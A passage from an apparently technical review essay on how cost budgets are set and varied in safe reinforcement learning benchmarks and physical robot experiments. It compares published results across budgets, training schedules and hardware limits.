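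Some of these reversals are weak evidence. On the circle task at a budget of 10, the fixed multiplier leads the gradient update by 1.0, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 5.3 over ten runs, so the lead could be chance. The fixed multiplier lost first place because the PID method improved. The fixed multiplier itself hardly changed between the two budgets, with a cost of 3.9 when the researchers picked λ for a budget of 10 and 4.8 when they picked it for 25.

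The PID method's losses at a budget of 10 may come from its settings. On the goal task, it reduced cost only to 27.5, almost three times the budget, while keeping a return of 22.3. Spoor and colleagues tested a single PID configuration with very small gains, so the multiplier may have risen too slowly to enforce the tighter budget. They acknowledge that other settings need testing.

When the budget dropped from 25 to 10 on the goal task, the gradient-updated method's return fell by 71%, from 22.83 to 6.62, which is much too large a fall to be noise. Its cost fell from 25.5 to 9.1, so it lost about one unit of return for each unsafe step avoided. Return fell by 92% on the button task and 87% on the push task.

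On the running tasks, by contrast, cutting the budget from 400 to 25 reduced the gradient-updated method's return by at most 8%. This fits the explanation that a runner can avoid nearly all cost by staying just below the speed limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude instead that the running tasks are more restrictive, because their slopes are generally steeper. But they also attribute the steeper slopes to differences in scale. Returns on the running tasks are in the thousands. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make any slope 100 times steeper without changing the task, so the percentage loss of return is a better measure for comparing tasks.

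Ant's return was higher with a budget of 25 than with a budget of 400. Any policy that meets the tighter budget also meets the looser one, so the best possible return at 400 is at least as high as at 25. Training must therefore have gone worse at 400. Someone allowed a budget of 400 would get a higher return from the policies trained at 25, but would only know this if the researchers had reported results for both budgets.

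The winning method on HalfCheetah at a budget of 400, the fixed multiplier, may have met the budget only on average. Its average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Costs in a 1,000-step episode must lie between 0 and 1,000, so a spread this large means that most runs were near one end or the other. The results are consistent with seven runs that stayed within the speed limit and three that exceeded it at almost every step. If those three earned about 7,000, as unconstrained PPO did in Ji and colleagues' tests, and the other seven about 2,900, the average return would be about 4,100, close to the reported 4,089. In that case, none of the ten policies would have a return near the average, and three would be far over the budget.

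### Budgets chosen from the frontier

Spoor and colleagues recommend that researchers test at several budgets, at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter:

| Task | Recommended budgets |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

None of these budgets is 25. The researchers trained the three methods at only five of the 17 recommended combinations of task and budget, using a budget of 10 on the push task and 400 on each of the four running tasks. We don't know how the methods would rank at the other 12.

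These budgets are useful for comparing algorithms, since a method that copes with a strict budget may not take full advantage of a loose one, but they don't measure how much harm is acceptable. A budget of 400 lets a robot break its speed limit on 40% of the steps in a full episode, and it was chosen from the shape of a curve. Changing the reward function would change that curve and might change the recommended budgets, even though speeding would be just as dangerous.

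The curve also depends on the training algorithm. The researchers used PPO, and report that the curves had different shapes in early results with SAC, which reuses stored past experience. A better algorithm could move the bend to a lower cost.

### Should harder tasks have larger budgets?

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set each task's budget by how difficult they consider it. They allow a cost of 5 on three running tasks, 20 when the Point robot drives to goals, 35 when it pushes a box and 40 when it presses buttons. They call this standard practice, although Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe use 25 for every task.

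The PbCRL paper is mainly about learning the cost function. PbCRL learns it from comparisons of which of two episodes is safer, and from labels that mark each episode as safe or unsafe. In the robot experiments, a program generates these labels from the true cost and the budget, so the budget also determines which episodes PbCRL learns to classify as unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost, serves as a reference.

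Li and colleagues argue that a uniform budget is often uninformative, because a loose limit makes easy tasks meaningless and a tight limit makes hard tasks impossible. To check this, they retrained all their methods with a budget of 20 on every task. These are the results for the two hardest tasks:

| Task | Budget | PPO-Lagrangian's return | PPO-Lagrangian's cost | PbCRL's return | PbCRL's cost |
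|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.2 | 3.20 | 34.9 |
| Push | 20 | 1.81 | 19.8 | 1.77 | 20.7 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.3 | 8.73 | 37.5 |
| Button | 20 | 2.62 | 18.5 | 1.78 | 19.1 |

They describe the returns at a budget of 20 as near zero and the methods as indistinguishable. The drop is large, but PPO-Lagrangian still kept 38% of its return on the push task and 29% on the button task.

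The methods were not much easier to tell apart at the larger budgets, either. On the button task, PPO-Lagrangian, PbCRL and PPO-BT (an older way of learning costs from comparisons) had returns between 8.7 and 9.0 with a budget of 40, and between 1.8 and 2.6 with a budget of 20. PPO-BT differed from the others in its cost, which was over the budget both times.

On the push task, Safety Gym's ranking rule puts PbCRL ahead of PPO-Lagrangian at a budget of 35 but behind it at a budget of 20, because PbCRL stays within the budget only at 35 and PPO-Lagrangian only at 20. The margins are about 1 or less, so the reversal is probably noise.

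The running tasks provide little support for the other half of the argument, that a loose budget makes easy tasks meaningless. When the budget rose from 5 to 20, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose to between 19.5 and 20.8, so the budget was still limiting the robots' behavior. Their returns rose by only 1% to 7%.

We can combine these results with those of Spoor and colleagues, who also trained PPO-Lagrangian with the Point robot on goal, push and button tasks. Their returns are in the rows for 10 and 25, and the rest are from Li and colleagues:

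| Budget | Goal | Push | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 23.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 22.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 35 | Not tested | 4.8 | Not tested |
| 40 | Not tested | Not tested | 9.0 |

The two groups used different code, so small differences between their results mean little. The results broadly support one of Li and colleagues' premises, that the same budget can be mild on one task and severe on another. When the budget was lowered from 25 to 20, the robot on the goal task lost no return, while the robots on the other two tasks lost more than half of theirs.

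A harder task should not necessarily have a larger budget. Budgets of 20 for driving to goals and 40 for pressing buttons allow the button-pressing robot twice as many unsafe contacts, though its collisions are no less harmful. Collisions are also no less harmful in Fetch, which SafeVLA gives a larger budget. The button task also has moving obstacles, and if these represent people or other robots, its budget should arguably be smaller.

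Difficulty also depends on the algorithms available. If a new algorithm could press buttons easily, then by this reasoning the budget should fall, just as a budget set relative to a baseline falls when the baseline improves.

A better argument for the larger budget would be that pressing buttons is worth more than reaching goals, but Li and colleagues do not claim this. A difficult task can justify more risk if it is valuable enough. Hospitals, for example, accept more complications from heart surgery than from removing a mole because the patient has more to gain.

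There is also no agreed way to turn a task's difficulty into a budget. Li and colleagues give the push task a budget of 35 and the goal task 20. In the recommendations based on slopes, the stricter of the two budgets is lower for the push task (10) than for the goal task (15). Researchers developing algorithms can reasonably choose a budget at which the robot still learns something. But if no method can press buttons well with fewer than 20 violations, people who need that level of safety should know, and a benchmark that tests only at a budget of 40 would not reveal this failure.

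### Four robot hands at a piano

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) varies the budget over a much wider range. In this benchmark, simulated robot hands play the piano. The budget test uses four hands playing *The Great Gate of Kiev*, and the cost at each step measures how far the combined power of their motors exceeds a limit.

The benchmark's default budgets are 2% of the number of steps in the piece for costs that measure the size of a violation, and 5% for costs that record whether a violation occurs or what share of the joints is involved. Xu and colleagues give no reason for these percentages. Scaling with length has the advantage that long and short pieces get the same allowance per step. This piece lasts 720 steps, so its default budget at 2% is 14.4.

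They trained two algorithms, CPO and CUP, with budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. They measured reward, cost and how accurately the hands pressed the right keys. CPO played worse at the two smaller budgets than at the two larger ones, as we would expect if power limits make playing harder. CUP showed no such pattern, and its final accuracy was lowest at 144, the loosest budget. As with Ant, a looser budget cannot make the task harder, so CUP's lower accuracy at 144 must be due to either the training or chance.

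Each result comes from only three training runs, so the results could well be due to chance. Both algorithms also finished with costs above the smallest budget, 4.32, so the test does not show how well the hands could play within it. The algorithms trained for 5 million steps, and longer training might have helped.

Another test in *OmniPiano* changes how strict a budget is without changing its value. Xu and colleagues compared two, three and four hands on the same piece, with the same total power allowance and a budget of 14.4. Four hands earned less reward than two and had more trouble keeping their cost down. But each hand's share of the allowance is half as large with four hands as with two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of this tighter limit from the difficulty of coordinating more hands.

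### A faster benchmark that still uses 25

Computing time has been one reason to test at a single budget. In *CRAX* (June 2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues largely remove this obstacle by running both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor. Their benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They tested seven safe algorithms and unconstrained PPO, with ten runs of 500 million steps for each combination. The evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

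They call a policy safe when its episode cost is below 25, and they count a win for the algorithm with the highest return among the safe ones. Some of the totals over the 24 combinations of task and level are:

| Algorithm | Wins | Share of results below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| Unconstrained PPO | 2 | 12% |

P3O increases a penalty on cost when the policy breaks the constraint. Like the earlier rankings, its lead in wins depends on using a cost budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe far more often than P3O but usually had a lower return.

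Unconstrained PPO could win because the budget does not always restrict anything. At the easiest level, its final cost was below the budget of 25 on two tasks, a humanoid crouching under a low ceiling and a two-legged walker stepping around hazards. On those tasks, differences between the algorithms reflect how well they learned to move, and staying within the budget is no evidence that an algorithm can enforce a constraint.

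Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost followed the budget in every environment. The return fell much more when the budget was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised from 25 to 35. This matches the circle task in Safety-Gymnasium, where return rises steeply with cost at low costs and more slowly at higher ones.

The test covers only one algorithm, so it can't show whether P3O would still lead at a budget of 15 or 35. SafeVLA's test of three budgets also covers only one algorithm. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Six of the seven safe algorithms use the budget in training, and running all six at both extra budgets would have added about three weeks on one processor.

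Their other experiments show how much results can change for reasons other than the budget. On the box-pushing task, they changed a setting that limits how far PPO can move the policy in one update. The returns of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The number of runs also affected how precisely they could estimate the mean. With two runs per method, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side, compared with 40% for three runs and 22% for five. If the best method changes between two budgets, the change is hard to interpret when researchers ran each method only three times or tuned it at only one of the budgets.

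### One budget or several?

A result at one budget can show what return and cost a method reached on that task. If two methods have similar costs and enough runs, it can also show which performs better at that level of cost. It can't show whether the same method would be better at half the budget. For example, anyone who saw only the button task results at a budget of 25 would choose the PID controller, but at a budget of 10 its cost was 15.6, which is over the limit.

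Testing methods at several budgets lets readers check whether the ranking depends on the budget. If one method has the highest return at every budget, people who disagree about the right budget can still agree on the method. If the ranking changes, the researchers can report the budgets at which it changes, and readers can look at the results for the budgets relevant to their robot.

Comparing methods across budgets requires training every method at every budget. If researchers vary the budget for a new method but run its competitors only at the default, they learn how the new method responds to the budget, but can compare the methods at only one budget. Researchers could keep a budget of 25 for comparison with older papers, and add one from the steep part of the reward-cost frontier and one from the flat part. They should choose these budgets before they see the results.

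Testing several budgets also shows how much return is lost when the robot is made safer. On the goal task, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 reduced unsafe steps by about 16 per episode and return by 71%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the hazards represent.

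## Can the budget be scheduled, learned or chosen after training?

A policy must meet the target budget once it is trained, but it can train with a different one. A looser training budget can help a robot explore. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) gives a small example in which an agent on a grid has to cross a river to reach its goal. Each river tile costs 1 and the shortest crossing takes five tiles, so with a budget of 5 the agent can only succeed by going straight across. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both learned to stay at the starting point. With a looser budget, an agent can cross by a less direct route at first and straighten it later.

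Starting with a looser budget can also keep the multiplier λ steadier. If an early policy has a cost of 60 and the step size is 0.035, the plain update rule raises λ by about 1.2 per update with a budget of 25, but by only 0.35 with a budget of 50. The smaller increase gives the policy more time to respond before cost outweighs reward.

The opposite choice is to train with a budget stricter than the target, which leaves a margin for runs that overshoot. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained the Point robot on the level 1 goal task with a PID-controlled multiplier and a budget of 25. Over the last 15 rounds of training, the cost averaged 25.6 with a standard deviation of 3.6, so a policy saved at a random round would exceed 25 about half the time. If the costs are normally distributed and their spread stays the same,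 the average would have to fall to about 19 to keep 95% of rounds within 25. That margin could greatly reduce return on the push and button tasks, where return fell steeply at budgets below 25.

### Simmer starts strict

Sootla and several of the same colleagues had already given policies a running count of their remaining budget in *Sauté RL*. Their later method, Simmer, uses this count to change the budget during training:

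1. Start each episode with the count at the current training budget.
2. Train for one round and measure the cost.
3. Choose the budget for the next round, and repeat.

The count matters, for example, when two routes cross inside a hazard and each is within budget on its own. A robot that switches routes at the crossing may exceed the budget, and without the count it can't determine which route it arrived by.

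In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues started with a budget of 10 and raised it by 5 every 200 rounds until it reached 25. Each round had 53,248 steps, so the robot trained for about 10.6 million steps before each increase. They compared this schedule with a fixed budget of 25, using the PID-controlled multiplier for both:

| Task, level 1 | Return, Simmer and fixed | Final cost, Simmer and fixed | Cost rate over training, Simmer and fixed |
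|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 25.2 and 26.2 | 24.6 and 25.6 | 0.0177 and 0.0251 |
| Point, button | 10.4 and 10.5 | 24.4 and 24.0 | 0.0183 and 0.0256 |
| Point, push | 10.3 and 10.5 | 25.9 and 23.6 | 0.0177 and 0.0228 |
| Car, goal | 24.0 and 27.5 | 25.3 and 22.7 | 0.0178 and 0.0255 |
| Car, button | 1.9 and 1.1 | 26.0 and 25.0 | 0.0181 and 0.0255 |
| Car, push | 8.0 and 6.7 | 17.6 and 19.4 | 0.0144 and 0.0201 |

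Simmer cut the cost rate during training by 22% to 30%, but the final policies were no better overall. The size of the cut follows almost directly from the schedule. If the robot spends equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 per 1,000 steps, its average budget is 17.5, a cost rate of 0.0175. Simmer's cost rate was close to that on five of the six tasks. The robots mostly used whatever budget they had, so a lower budget early in training meant fewer violations.

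Simmer needs more training data because it learns a series of policies instead of one. Sootla and colleagues found that a lower starting budget reduced the burst of violations at the start of training but did not eliminate it.

Two other versions of Simmer respond to the measured cost. PI Simmer follows a preset schedule but lowers the budget when cost runs above it. Q Simmer learns when to move up or down a list of budgets. Sootla and colleagues tested both on swinging up a pendulum, with a limit on every episode. Both reduced the number of episodes over the limit. PI Simmer did better, but someone has to decide when its schedule should change.

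Researchers still have to choose the target budget in all of these versions. In Safety Gym they used the usual 25, and they also had to choose a starting budget, the size of each increase and when to make it. Simmer's extra choices affect how much harm happens during training rather than how much harm the finished robot is allowed to do.

### CLiC starts loose

Shperberg and colleagues change the budget in the other direction. Their method, CLiC, starts with a training budget above the target and lowers it. They compare this to training rescue workers in warm water, where they can stay for 15 minutes, before sending them into cold water for three. Their simplest schedule lowers the budget in a straight line:

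d = p × d_target + (1 − p) × d_start

Here p is the fraction of training completed. With a starting budget of 100 and a target of 20, the budget is 60 halfway through training. Two other schedules follow curves between the same endpoints.

A dynamic version waits for the policy to settle, which it checks by comparing average return and cost over two consecutive windows of episodes. If neither has changed by more than 10% and the cost is within the current budget, it lowers the budget to slightly below the measured cost. If the policy has settled above the budget, it adds noise to the robot's actions to move the policy away from its current behavior.

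Shperberg and colleagues tested CLiC with the Car robot on Safety Gym's level 2 goal, button and push tasks. They relaxed the budget for the first 95% of 10 million steps and enforced the target budget for the rest. They plot the starting and target budgets but don't state the values in the text.

The dynamic version raised return by 40% to 900% over PPO-Lagrangian alone, and by 15% to 80% over CPO alone. Even a 900% gain may still leave the return low, because PPO-Lagrangian earned very little on level 2 tasks in Ray and colleagues' experiments. The policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian met the target, so their gains came at the required level of safety. CPO missed the target with or without CLiC.

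Starting with a loose budget can also teach a robot the wrong habit. In a second river grid, the agent may enter only one river tile, but it can reach the goal by a dry route. All three preset schedules produced agents that still broke the limit at the end of training. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian found the dry route when they trained with the target budget from the start. The dynamic version of CLiC also found it.

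In CLiC, the target budget is already set and the user has to choose a starting budget. One way is to work backwards from the total cost allowed during training. With the straight-line schedule, this total is at most the number of episodes times the average of the starting and target budgets, plus an allowance for errors in CPO's updates. For 1,000 episodes, a start of 100 and a target of 20, the limit is 60,000 before the allowance, compared with 20,000 if the budget stayed at 20. In a simulator, the extra 40,000 unsafe steps do no harm. On a real robot, the experimenters would have to decide whether the better final policy justifies them, and starting with a strict budget, as Simmer does, may be preferable.

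### Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization

Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that a preset schedule depends on expert knowledge of the task. Their method, ACPO, derives the next budget from what the policy has achieved:

1. Maximise reward while keeping cost within the current budget. Record the return.
2. Minimise cost while keeping return at or above the recorded level. The resulting cost becomes the new budget.
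3. Repeat until both numbers settle.
4. If cost has settled above the target, move the budget part of the way towards the target, and find the most similar policy that meets it. If cost has settled well below the target, raise the budget. Then return to the first step.

For example, if cost settles at 40, the target is 25 and the method halves the gap at each step, the next budget is 32.5.

The starting budget is a "large" value above the target, which Ma and colleagues do not specify in the text. The target was 25 in Safety-Gymnasium. The table gives return and then cost for four level 1 tasks. IPO is the algorithm that ACPO uses for its updates, here with a fixed budget:

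| Task | ACPO | IPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goal | 26.5 at 26.9 | 25.5 at 27.5 | 19.8 at 27.7 | 20.7 at 21.0 |
| Car, circle | 14.0 at 24.3 | 13.9 at 26.8 | 13.8 at 35.1 | 13.1 at 151.6 |
| Point, goal | 22.4 at 26.7 | 20.8 at 27.9 | 17.2 at 26.4 | 23.3 at 33.5 |
| Point, circle | 27.1 at 1.1 | 31.5 at 6.2 | 32.7 at 12.9 | 24.8 at 92.0 |

Ma and colleagues prefer the method with the highest return and the cost closest to the budget of 25, whether above or below it, so they count Car's goal task as a win for ACPO. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, PPO-Lagrangian would win because it was the only one of these four methods to stay within the budget. On Point's circle task, ACPO used less than 5% of its budget, and its return was 17% lower than that of CPO, which also stayed within the budget.

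ACPO did better on a simulated four-legged robot that follows speed commands. This task has eight costs, such as jerky actions and tilting too fast, each with a target of 2. All the methods met the targets. ACPO reached a normalised reward of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for IPO with fixed budgets and 0.86 for IPO with a preset schedule that started loose. The preset schedule gained almost nothing because the reward it built up early fell as the budgets tightened. ACPO avoids much of this loss by maintaining the return while it cuts cost. However, Ma and colleagues tested only one preset schedule, and a slower one might have done better.

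ACPO removes one human choice, the path the budget takes during training. Someone still sets the target budget, the starting budget, how much of the gap to close at each step, and how long each step lasts.

### Meta SAC-Lag tunes a different threshold

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the safety threshold itself during training and has no target value to return it to. The threshold, ε, limits the average output of a safety critic over situations stored from earlier training, so it is not a cost budget per episode. The critic here predicts the discounted probability that the policy will fail.

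The discount factor for safety is 0.6, so a failure that is certain to happen ten steps ahead counts as only 0.006. An ε of 0.5 is therefore a poor guide to how many episodes will end in failure.

Each update has three parts. The algorithm first adjusts the multiplier λ according to whether predicted failure is above or below ε. It then updates the policy with the new λ. Finally, it takes a fresh batch of stored situations, calculates how a small change in ε would have altered the updated policy, and moves ε in the direction that increases

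λ × predicted failure − predicted return

The policy update is designed to decrease this quantity, and the ε update to increase it. Honari and colleagues explain that ε should capture the policy's worst-case performance. The formula doesn't include how much failure the robot's users would accept.

The results differ widely in safety. The researchers ended an episode at the first violation and measured how often this happened during training. They compared Meta SAC-Lag with the same algorithm using a fixed ε, which they tuned by hand to between 0.4 and 0.6:

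| Task | Episodes with a violation, tuned ε | Episodes with a violation, fixed ε |
|---|---|---|
| Push a box without toppling it | 0.4% | 66% |
| Rotate an egg by hand | 11% | 21% |
| Close a drawer | 20% | 69% |
| Drive in a circle | 31% | 10% |
| Humanoid running | 49% | 42% |

Automatic tuning was safer on three tasks and less safe on two. It saved the researchers from searching for a good ε, which matters when every trial adds wear to a real machine, and they later trained a physical Kinova arm to pour coffee. But the violation rate was 0.4% on one task and 49% on another, and the researchers chose neither figure. They still set the starting value of λ by hand for each task, at anything from 10 to 1,000. Meta SAC-Lag thus replaces a choice about safety with a choice of training settings.

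### Setting the budget after training

A policy can instead learn many levels of caution, which lets the user choose one at deployment. *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called DVAC that does this by giving the policy the multiplier λ as an input. Each training episode uses a random λ, so the policy learns to act more cautiously when λ is higher.

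Users would rather specify a budget than a multiplier, so DVAC converts the budget into a multiplier, λ. In theory, expected cost never rises as λ rises. DVAC can therefore try a value of λ, use a cost critic to predict the expected cost, and raise λ if the prediction is above the budget or lower it if the prediction is below. This binary search finds a suitable λ in a few steps, without retraining.

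On four modified Safety Gym tasks, the policy stayed within the requested budget, with a realised cost between 63% and 100% of it. On Point's goal task, however, DVAC's safest setting had an average cost of 10.1, so it could not meet a budget of 5.

The robot's cost matched the requested budget less closely when the surroundings changed. Lee and colleagues trained a policy with eight hazards and tested it with four and with twelve. When the program chose λ from the robot's latest situations, the cost was 17.2 with four hazards and 33.2 with twelve. When it used stored training data, the costs were 12.4 and 36.6. Using the latest situations therefore narrowed the difference but did not hold the cost steady.

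They also transferred policies from simulation to a Jackal, a wheeled robot with a laser scanner, which drove to goals among walls, obstacles and pedestrians:

| Method | Real reward | Real cost | Cost in crowded simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVAC | 25.0 | 3.7 | 68.4 |
| OffTRC | 27.4 | 17.6 | 69.8 |
| CPO | 22.8 | 27.5 | 81.4 |
| SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier | 26.1 | 27.6 | 83.8 |

In the real test, DVAC incurred about a fifth of the cost of OffTRC, the next safest method, and earned 9% less reward. In the crowded simulation, its advantage almost disappeared. The table shows that the robot drove carefully, but it does not list a requested budget, so we can't tell whether the robot met one. DVAC's training is also unsuitable for a real robot, because it keeps trying values of λ that produce reckless driving until training ends.

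*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) avoids that problem by learning from recorded data. Its method, BCRL, first estimates the lowest future cost that could follow each action, ignoring reward. It then trains a policy that receives the remaining budget as an input and favours reward among the actions whose estimated cost fits within that budget. If 12 units remain, the policy can choose an action with a lowest future cost of 9 units, but not one with a lowest future cost of 15.

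When an action's outcome is random, the new budget depends on where the robot lands. Suppose the robot takes the first action, which leaves 3 units to spare, and is equally likely to land in a state where at least 4 more units are unavoidable or one where at least 14 are. If we ignore discounting, BCRL sets the new budget to the unavoidable cost plus the spare 3 units, which gives 7 or 17. The average is still 12, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that expected cost stays within the original budget if the cost estimates are right. But the robot gets a larger budget when it lands in the worse state, so a requested budget of 12 does not cap the cost of any single episode at 12.

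Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on the 38 tasks of DSRL, with three budgets per task. Averaged over the three budgets, the realised cost was below the budget on every task. It averaged 57% of the budget on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 67% on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 81% on a set of driving tasks, and on one task it was only 6%. Among the other methods that accept a budget after training, CAPS exceeded the budget on 4 of the 38 tasks and CDT on 17, while CCAC's cost on one button task was 11 times the budget.

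These averages can hide failures at individual budgets. If a policy uses 180% of the smallest budget, 40% of the middle one and 20% of the largest, the average is 80% and the policy appears safe. Someone who needs the smallest budget should look at the result for that budget alone.

### Choosing between 5, 10 and 25

DVAC and BCRL do not remove the human choice, but they move it to a better place. Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot whose policy offers budgets of 5, 10 and 25. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot is within half a metre of a person. The hospital tries each setting in its own corridors:

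| Requested budget | Measured cost per delivery | Deliveries per hour | Close steps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 10 | 9 | 16 | 144 |
| 25 | 22 | 20 | 440 |

The policy meets all three budgets, so meeting the constraint is no reason to prefer one of them. Raising the budget from 5 to 10 gains four deliveries an hour and adds 96 close steps, or 24 for each extra delivery. Raising it from 10 to 25 gains another four deliveries and adds 296 close steps, or 74 for each. A budget of 10 is the best of the three if the hospital would accept between 24 and 74 close steps for one more delivery. If it would accept fewer, it should choose 5, and if it would accept more, it should choose 25.

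No algorithm can supply that exchange rate, because it depends on who is in the corridor and what the robot is carrying. But the hospital can choose a budget using its own measurements, which the researchers who fixed a budget before training could not do. It can also set the budget to 5 during visiting hours and 25 at night. A manager who is behind on deliveries could then switch to 25 at noon, so the hospital also has to decide who may change the setting.

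## How are limits chosen for physical robots?

A simulated robot can spend 25 steps in a hazard without damage, but a real one can burn out a motor or break a leg. Engineers can look up a motor's torque rating and measure how far a joint turns before it hits the frame. These figures help to set the limit inside the cost function, which determines whether a step counts as unsafe. It is less clear that they help with choosing the budget, which sets how often the robot may cross that limit.

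Some hardware tests give little information about how limits are chosen. Lee and colleagues' table for DVAC on a real Jackal robot lists no requested budget. SafeVLA's pick-up policy also transferred to a real robot, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, but its budget came from FLaRe's collisions in simulation. Other experiments give enough detail to trace both numbers.

### A damage limit for a robot arm

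Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, tried to set a budget on damage itself. They taught a PR2, a research robot with two arms, to swirl a cup in a horizontal circle without spilling the contents. The policy learned in simulation and could misbehave on the real arm until it adapted, so the robot started with a low cap on its joint torques. The cap rose as the robot proved safe.

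Their damage model has three parts:

1. Damage can happen only when the robot breaks a safety constraint. Here, that means tilting the cup past the largest angle that carries no risk of spilling. The unsafety rate, p_u, is the fraction of steps on which this happens.
2. The worst damage the robot can do on such a step is proportional to the torque cap, T_lim.
3. Expected damage is then at most p_u × T_lim, once the constant of proportionality is set to 1, and it must not exceed a limit called D_safe.

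The constraint is therefore

p_u × T_lim ≤ D_safe

In simulation, the limit D_safe was 0.5. With a torque cap of 0.5 newton-metres (N·m) or less, the robot could tilt the cup on every step and still meet the limit. At 3 N·m, the highest cap allowed, it could tilt the cup on at most 17% of steps.

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures p_u and adds two allowances, one for new torques that a higher cap would permit and one for the change in the policy. It then divides D_safe by the total to get the next cap. With the settings for the adaptation phase, the policy allowance is about 13 percentage points. If p_u is 30% and the torque allowance is 10 points, the total is 53%, and with a D_safe of 1.3 the new cap would be about 2.5 N·m. A separate rule limits each increase to 5%, so a cap of 1.8 N·m would rise only to 1.89 N·m. In simulation, removing either allowance led to damage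 above the limit.

On the real PR2, Held and colleagues raised D_safe from 0.5 to 1.3, and they give no reason for either value. Friction was probably part of the reason. The real arm was much stiffer than the simulated one, so they had to start the torque cap at 1.8 N·m to get it moving. At that cap, a D_safe of 0.5 would have required the robot to keep the cup upright on 72% of steps from the start, while a D_safe of 1.3 required only 28%. If friction is the explanation, they tolerated more damage because the joints were stiff, not because they considered spills more acceptable. The higher starting cap also broke the method's condition that the first cap be below D_safe, which ensures that even a policy that is always unsafe stays within the limit.

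The expected damage calculated by the model stayed below 1.3 in all three runs on the real robot. In a separate test, the researchers filled the cup with almonds and counted how many fell out in 8.3 minutes. Their method spilled an average of 7.8 almonds over five trials, compared with 18.2 for a baseline without torque limits.

Held and colleagues left the relation between torque and damage outside the scope of their paper, so D_safe is expressed in newton-metres and can't be compared with a loss. They could have counted the almonds spilled per unsafe step at several torque caps and used the result in place of the assumed constant. An owner could then have calculated D_safe from an acceptable rate of loss, such as one almond a minute.

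### Seven legged robots with the same allowance

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues trained walking controllers for seven legged robots and ran two of the robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, on real terrain. Their software reads the limits on joint speed and torque from each robot's description file, which lists its motor specifications. The researchers set other limits less formally. For Atlas, a humanoid, they set the range of the hip joints by watching online videos of the robot walking. They chose thresholds for foot slip and unwanted body motion after looking at training logs.

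Kim and colleagues use the same allowance, 0.025, for crossing the limits on joint angle, joint speed, joint torque, body contact and posture in all seven robots, which weigh between 11 and 135 kilograms. They explain that an allowance of zero is hard to meet when events are random, so they used "a fairly small value". An allowance of 0.025 equals 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, though they mention no connection with Safety Gym.

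The 0.025 limit on joint cost is looser than it looks, because a robot could overload one joint on 30% of its steps and still comply. The cost at each step is the share of the robot's 12 joints that are outside their range, so one overloaded joint adds only 1/12. A motor's rating applies to that motor, so averaging over all 12 makes little sense if the aim is to protect each one.

In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo's costs were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for speed and 0.002 for torque, all well below the allowance. If only one joint at a time exceeded its torque limit, a torque cost of 0.002 would mean a total of 36 seconds over the limit.

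The margin comes partly from the training algorithm, which penalises a policy more steeply as it approaches the allowance. When Kim and colleagues varied that steepness in simulation and kept the allowance at 0.025, Raibo's joint-angle cost ranged from 0.004 to 0.023. A setting with no physical meaning therefore strongly affected how often the robot left its joint range.

### Termination probabilities instead of a budget

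*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses no cost budget. It trains Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose actuators should not apply more than 3 N·m. Each time the simulated robot breaks a limit, the algorithm scales down all the reward the robot could still receive in the episode, as if the episode had ended with some probability. That probability grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum set for each constraint. If the maximum is 0.25 and the violation is half as large as the worst recent ones, the robot loses 12.5% of its future reward.

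The maximum is 1 for hard constraints, which cover knee and body collisions and the force on each foot. For soft constraints, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The torque limit is soft, even though it protects the actuators. When the researchers made every constraint hard, the robot learned nothing. They thought strict enforcement had hindered exploration. *SoloParkour* (2024), a follow-up, keeps the same division.

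The frequency of violations is then a result of training rather than a requirement. On a real obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform, two versions of the method gave these averages:

| How training defined the walking task | Obstacles crossed | Time above 3 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward | 79% | 0.5% |
| As another constraint | 91% | 1.7% |

The second version spent more than three times as long above the torque limit as the first. It also crossed more obstacles, mainly because the first often would not climb stairs sideways. Choosing between them requires knowing how exceeding the limit 1.7% of the time affects the actuators. Chane-Sane and colleagues do not measure wear, so the 3 N·m limit alone is not enough to decide.

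### Physical limits also involve choices

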